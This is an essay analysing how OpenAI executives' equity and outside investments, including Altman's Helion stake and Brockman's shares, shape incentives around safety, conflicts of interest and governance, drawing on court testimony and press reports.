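A stake can also encourage caution, since an accident might destroy the company. Suppose that releasing the model untested carries a 1% chance of an accident that wipes out OpenAI's $500 billion value and does $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. Testing removes the risk. For shareholders, it prevents an expected loss of:

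1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

The shareholders' expected loss from an accident is less than the $10 billion the delay costs them, so shareholders who cared only about money would release the model. But the delay also spares the public an expected loss of $20 billion, so it is well worth the cost overall. If the chance of an accident were 3%, the shareholders' expected loss would be $15 billion and they would want the delay too. Shares give a chief executive a reason to avoid accidents that would ruin the company, but no reason to consider the harm to other people.

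The Foundation's directors are supposed to consider that harm. They would not personally lose the $2.6 billion, but the Foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work. So even a chief executive without shares would answer to a board with a financial reason to hesitate over a delay.

US nonprofit law is more lenient toward an outside investor such as Microsoft than toward a chief executive with a personal stake. Benjamin Leff (2024), a scholar of nonprofit law, explained the difference in ProMarket some months before the reports about Altman's stake. "Private inurement" happens when someone with influence over a nonprofit uses that influence to get an excessive benefit. Altman has such influence as chief executive and a board member. If he received an excessive benefit, the tax authorities could penalize him and any directors who knowingly approved it.

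By Leff's account, a 7% stake could have been legal if Altman's return was not excessive compared with what someone without his influence could get. The independent directors would have been the first to judge that. They could have cited Thelander's median to defend the percentage, but they would still have had to explain why a chief executive who had worked for years without shares now needed $10.5 billion worth.

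*Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, called for a stricter rule. It asked the attorneys general to find out whether any director would receive equity or another "direct or indirect" personal interest in the new company, and argued that most of the board should have neither. It also noted that Altman had said several times that a for-profit company has perverse incentives when it tries to build AGI, and asked what had changed.

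Taking a stake would also have undone a public signal. Altman had cited his lack of equity before the Senate, and a former OpenAI employee told Goldman and colleagues that the "optics are really difficult" after Altman had used it for so long as evidence of good intentions. The signal carried some weight because few people turn down billions of dollars for show. But it is evidence only about Altman's interest in money from OpenAI, and he had other ways to profit from the company's decisions.

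### Brockman's stake

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did take a stake. He testified in May 2026 that it was worth nearly $30 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about 3.5% of the company, half the 7% reported for Altman. A 2% fall in the company's value would cost Brockman about $600 million.

Musk's lawyers used Brockman's stake to argue that he had put money ahead of the charity. They showed the jury an entry from his 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" One of them asked why he had not given the $29 billion above that amount to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt objected and called the questioning "theatrical grandstanding." Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, compared Brockman to the president of a children's hospital who did the same thing.

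Brockman replied that the mission had always been his main motivation and that pay came second. He said the journal entries expressed frustration, not a plan, and that OpenAI's structure had produced "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history."

The journal entry is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich in 2017, two years before OpenAI had any equity to give him, but it does not show that his shares influenced a later decision. The growth of the Foundation's assets does not rule out that influence, because the same rise in OpenAI's value enriched both the Foundation and Brockman. Testing the critics' argument would require a case in which Brockman had to choose between safety and the share price.

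Brockman's finances also overlap with Altman's. In a May 8 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted testimony that Brockman held stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. That makes Brockman a less independent check on any deal involving Altman's investments.

### Altman's other investments

Altman acquired stakes in hundreds of startups while he ran Y Combinator, and some of them have since done business with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal examined these dealings in April 2026. *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* (Jin and Clark, 2026) reported that some of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 felt they knew too little about his holdings to tell how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. A new board set up an audit committee and a stronger policy on conflicts of interest, but did not publish the details.

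The largest known conflict involves Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman first invested in 2014 and put in another $375 million in 2021. When Helion was running short of cash, he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million. The investment would have lifted Helion's valuation more than sixfold, to about $35 billion, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's report.

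Altman later confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Financial disclosures in the case valued his stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion, so the proposed deal would have raised the paper value of his stake to roughly:

$1.65 billion × (35 ÷ 5.4) = $10.7 billion

This ignores dilution from the new shares Helion would have sold, and Altman could not easily have turned the gain into cash. But a single investment by OpenAI could have made his Helion stake worth about as much as the 7% OpenAI stake that Bloomberg reported in 2024.

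OpenAI declined to invest in Helion but signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from the company by 2035. Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Without OpenAI's money, Helion cut its target for the funding round to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, which would still be nearly triple its previous valuation.

Altman recused himself from OpenAI's decision on Helion because of his personal interest. At the trial, he said this covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." By that definition, a chief executive can suggest a deal, argue for it, and still count as recused if he leaves before the vote. The employees assessing the proposal still knew that Altman wanted it. According to the Journal, some of them avoided an internal channel for discussing it because they feared their messages could end up in court.

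Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until 2023 and the mother of four of Musk's children, testified about an earlier proposal to buy power from Helion. She said Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests and had not voted, so the formal safeguard worked in that case. She still found the idea "super out of left field" because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale.

The Journal described other overlaps:

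- While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked the Japanese investment group to back Helion too.
- He approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake. His family office, Hydrazine, had invested in Stoke. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active.
- OpenAI backed Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that Altman helped start. He sits on its board but owns no shares in it.

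Altman also helped negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit, in which he has a large personal stake. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to join because he knew the background best. In all, Musk's lawyers listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had holdings (The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI*). Altman denied using OpenAI to enrich himself.

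In OpenAI's published reply to the Journal, board chair Bret Taylor called Altman "uniquely qualified" to lead the company but did not address the investments. James Comer, who chairs the House committee, asked OpenAI for a briefing on its audit committee and for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He said he was concerned that executives could use charitable funds to inflate the value of companies they had invested in.

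These investments weaken the claim that Altman has nothing to gain from OpenAI's decisions. Unlike the conflict in the safety example, the conflict they create mainly affects whom OpenAI pays. But Altman can also profit from OpenAI's growth without owning its shares, because Helion stands to gain if OpenAI needs more electricity.

Jin and Clark point out that public companies usually deal with such conflicts of interest by paying executives in shares and barring them from large outside stakes. The shares would not be enough on their own. If OpenAI had put $500 million into Helion and lost all of it, Altman would have borne only $35 million of the loss through a 7% stake in OpenAI, against a possible paper gain of around $9 billion on Helion. The bar on outside stakes matters more, and OpenAI could impose one without giving Altman any equity. The rule that the open letter's signatories proposed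 would not have covered Helion, because it concerned only directors' interests in OpenAI.

### Power and reputation

Some of Altman's critics think people should look at his desire for power instead of money. *OpenAI #16* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Most of the people they interviewed agreed that Altman has "a relentless will to power" that sets him apart even from other industrialists. This is a judgment of character, and some of the people who made it had fallen out with him, but it matches a 2023 remark by his friend Paul Graham that Altman "likes power."

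A chief executive who wants to lead the most important company in AI has a reason to avoid delays whether or not he owns shares, because a rival could get ahead. Concern for his reputation could make him careful, since he would be blamed for a disaster, or it could make him rush to be first.

OpenAI's record since 2019 suggests that commercial pressure does not depend on the chief executive's shares. In 2023, the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that the team got 1% to 2%. Researchers there believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted by Axios, argued in 2025 that OpenAI had been worse than for-profit competitors such as Microsoft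 and Google about "subordinating safety concerns." He offered no measurements in that statement, but if he is even partly right, having a chief executive without equity did little to protect safety.

Pressure can come from other people's stakes instead. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return in 2023 to Microsoft and to a workforce OpenAI could not replace. Many of those employees had equity. Axios judged in 2025 that the nonprofit's board had since come "much more tightly under his control," which would make it harder for the directors to resist him if they thought he was moving too fast.

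If Altman cares mainly about power, a stake matters less than investors and critics assume. Investors would get less in return for the shares they gave him, and critics would have less reason to think the shares had changed him. It is hard to know how much less, because an extra $700 million might still sway someone who also cares about other things, and Altman does not claim that he has never cared about money.

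### What Altman said in October 2026

Altman told Vanity Fair that he used to be very motivated by money and still liked nice things, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Mark Guiducci, the magazine's global editorial director, asked whether he did the job for power instead. Altman said that "would be closer to true," and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and hoped to leave a mark. Vanity Fair disclosed in the interview that its parent company has a content deal with OpenAI.

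Altman called his decision not to take shares a mistake because most people do not think the way he does. He said that having no equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing." The news aggregator AllMind reports a similar explanation, that equity would have prevented "conspiracy theories" about his motives.

Altman's theory is plausible up to a point. People understand a founder who wants to get rich, and they look for hidden motives in one who says he doesn't. But much of the distrust had more specific causes, including his incomplete answer to the Senate and his outside investments. Owning OpenAI shares would not have removed those investments. Brockman's experience also counts against the theory, because he took the equity and Musk's lawyers made it their main evidence of greed.

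If Altman had taken a stake in 2019, when employees were getting theirs, it would probably have attracted little notice, but by 2024 he had spent years telling people he had none.

Altman also promised that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price after going public, though he said he thought the mission and good returns were compatible. When Guiducci asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the stock fell, Altman answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He added that OpenAI was willing to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. A month earlier, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he had said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

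The promise has some legal support. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general, the nonprofit's mission is part of the new company's charter and takes precedence on questions of safety and security. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, who signed the open letter, describes this as one of the major concessions the attorneys general won. The mission's precedence still depends on directors being willing to enforce it against a chief executive they support.

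Altman came closest to acting on the promise when he decided not to list OpenAI in 2026, citing safety. Waiting delayed a chance for employees and investors to sell their shares, but Altman lost little because he had none. That fits the critics' view that a chief executive without a stake finds it easier to be cautious. But Altman also had another reason to wait, having said on a podcast in December 2025 that he was "zero percent" excited to run a public company.

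If Altman had the 7% stake, keeping his promise could be very expensive. At the May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him about $6 billion.
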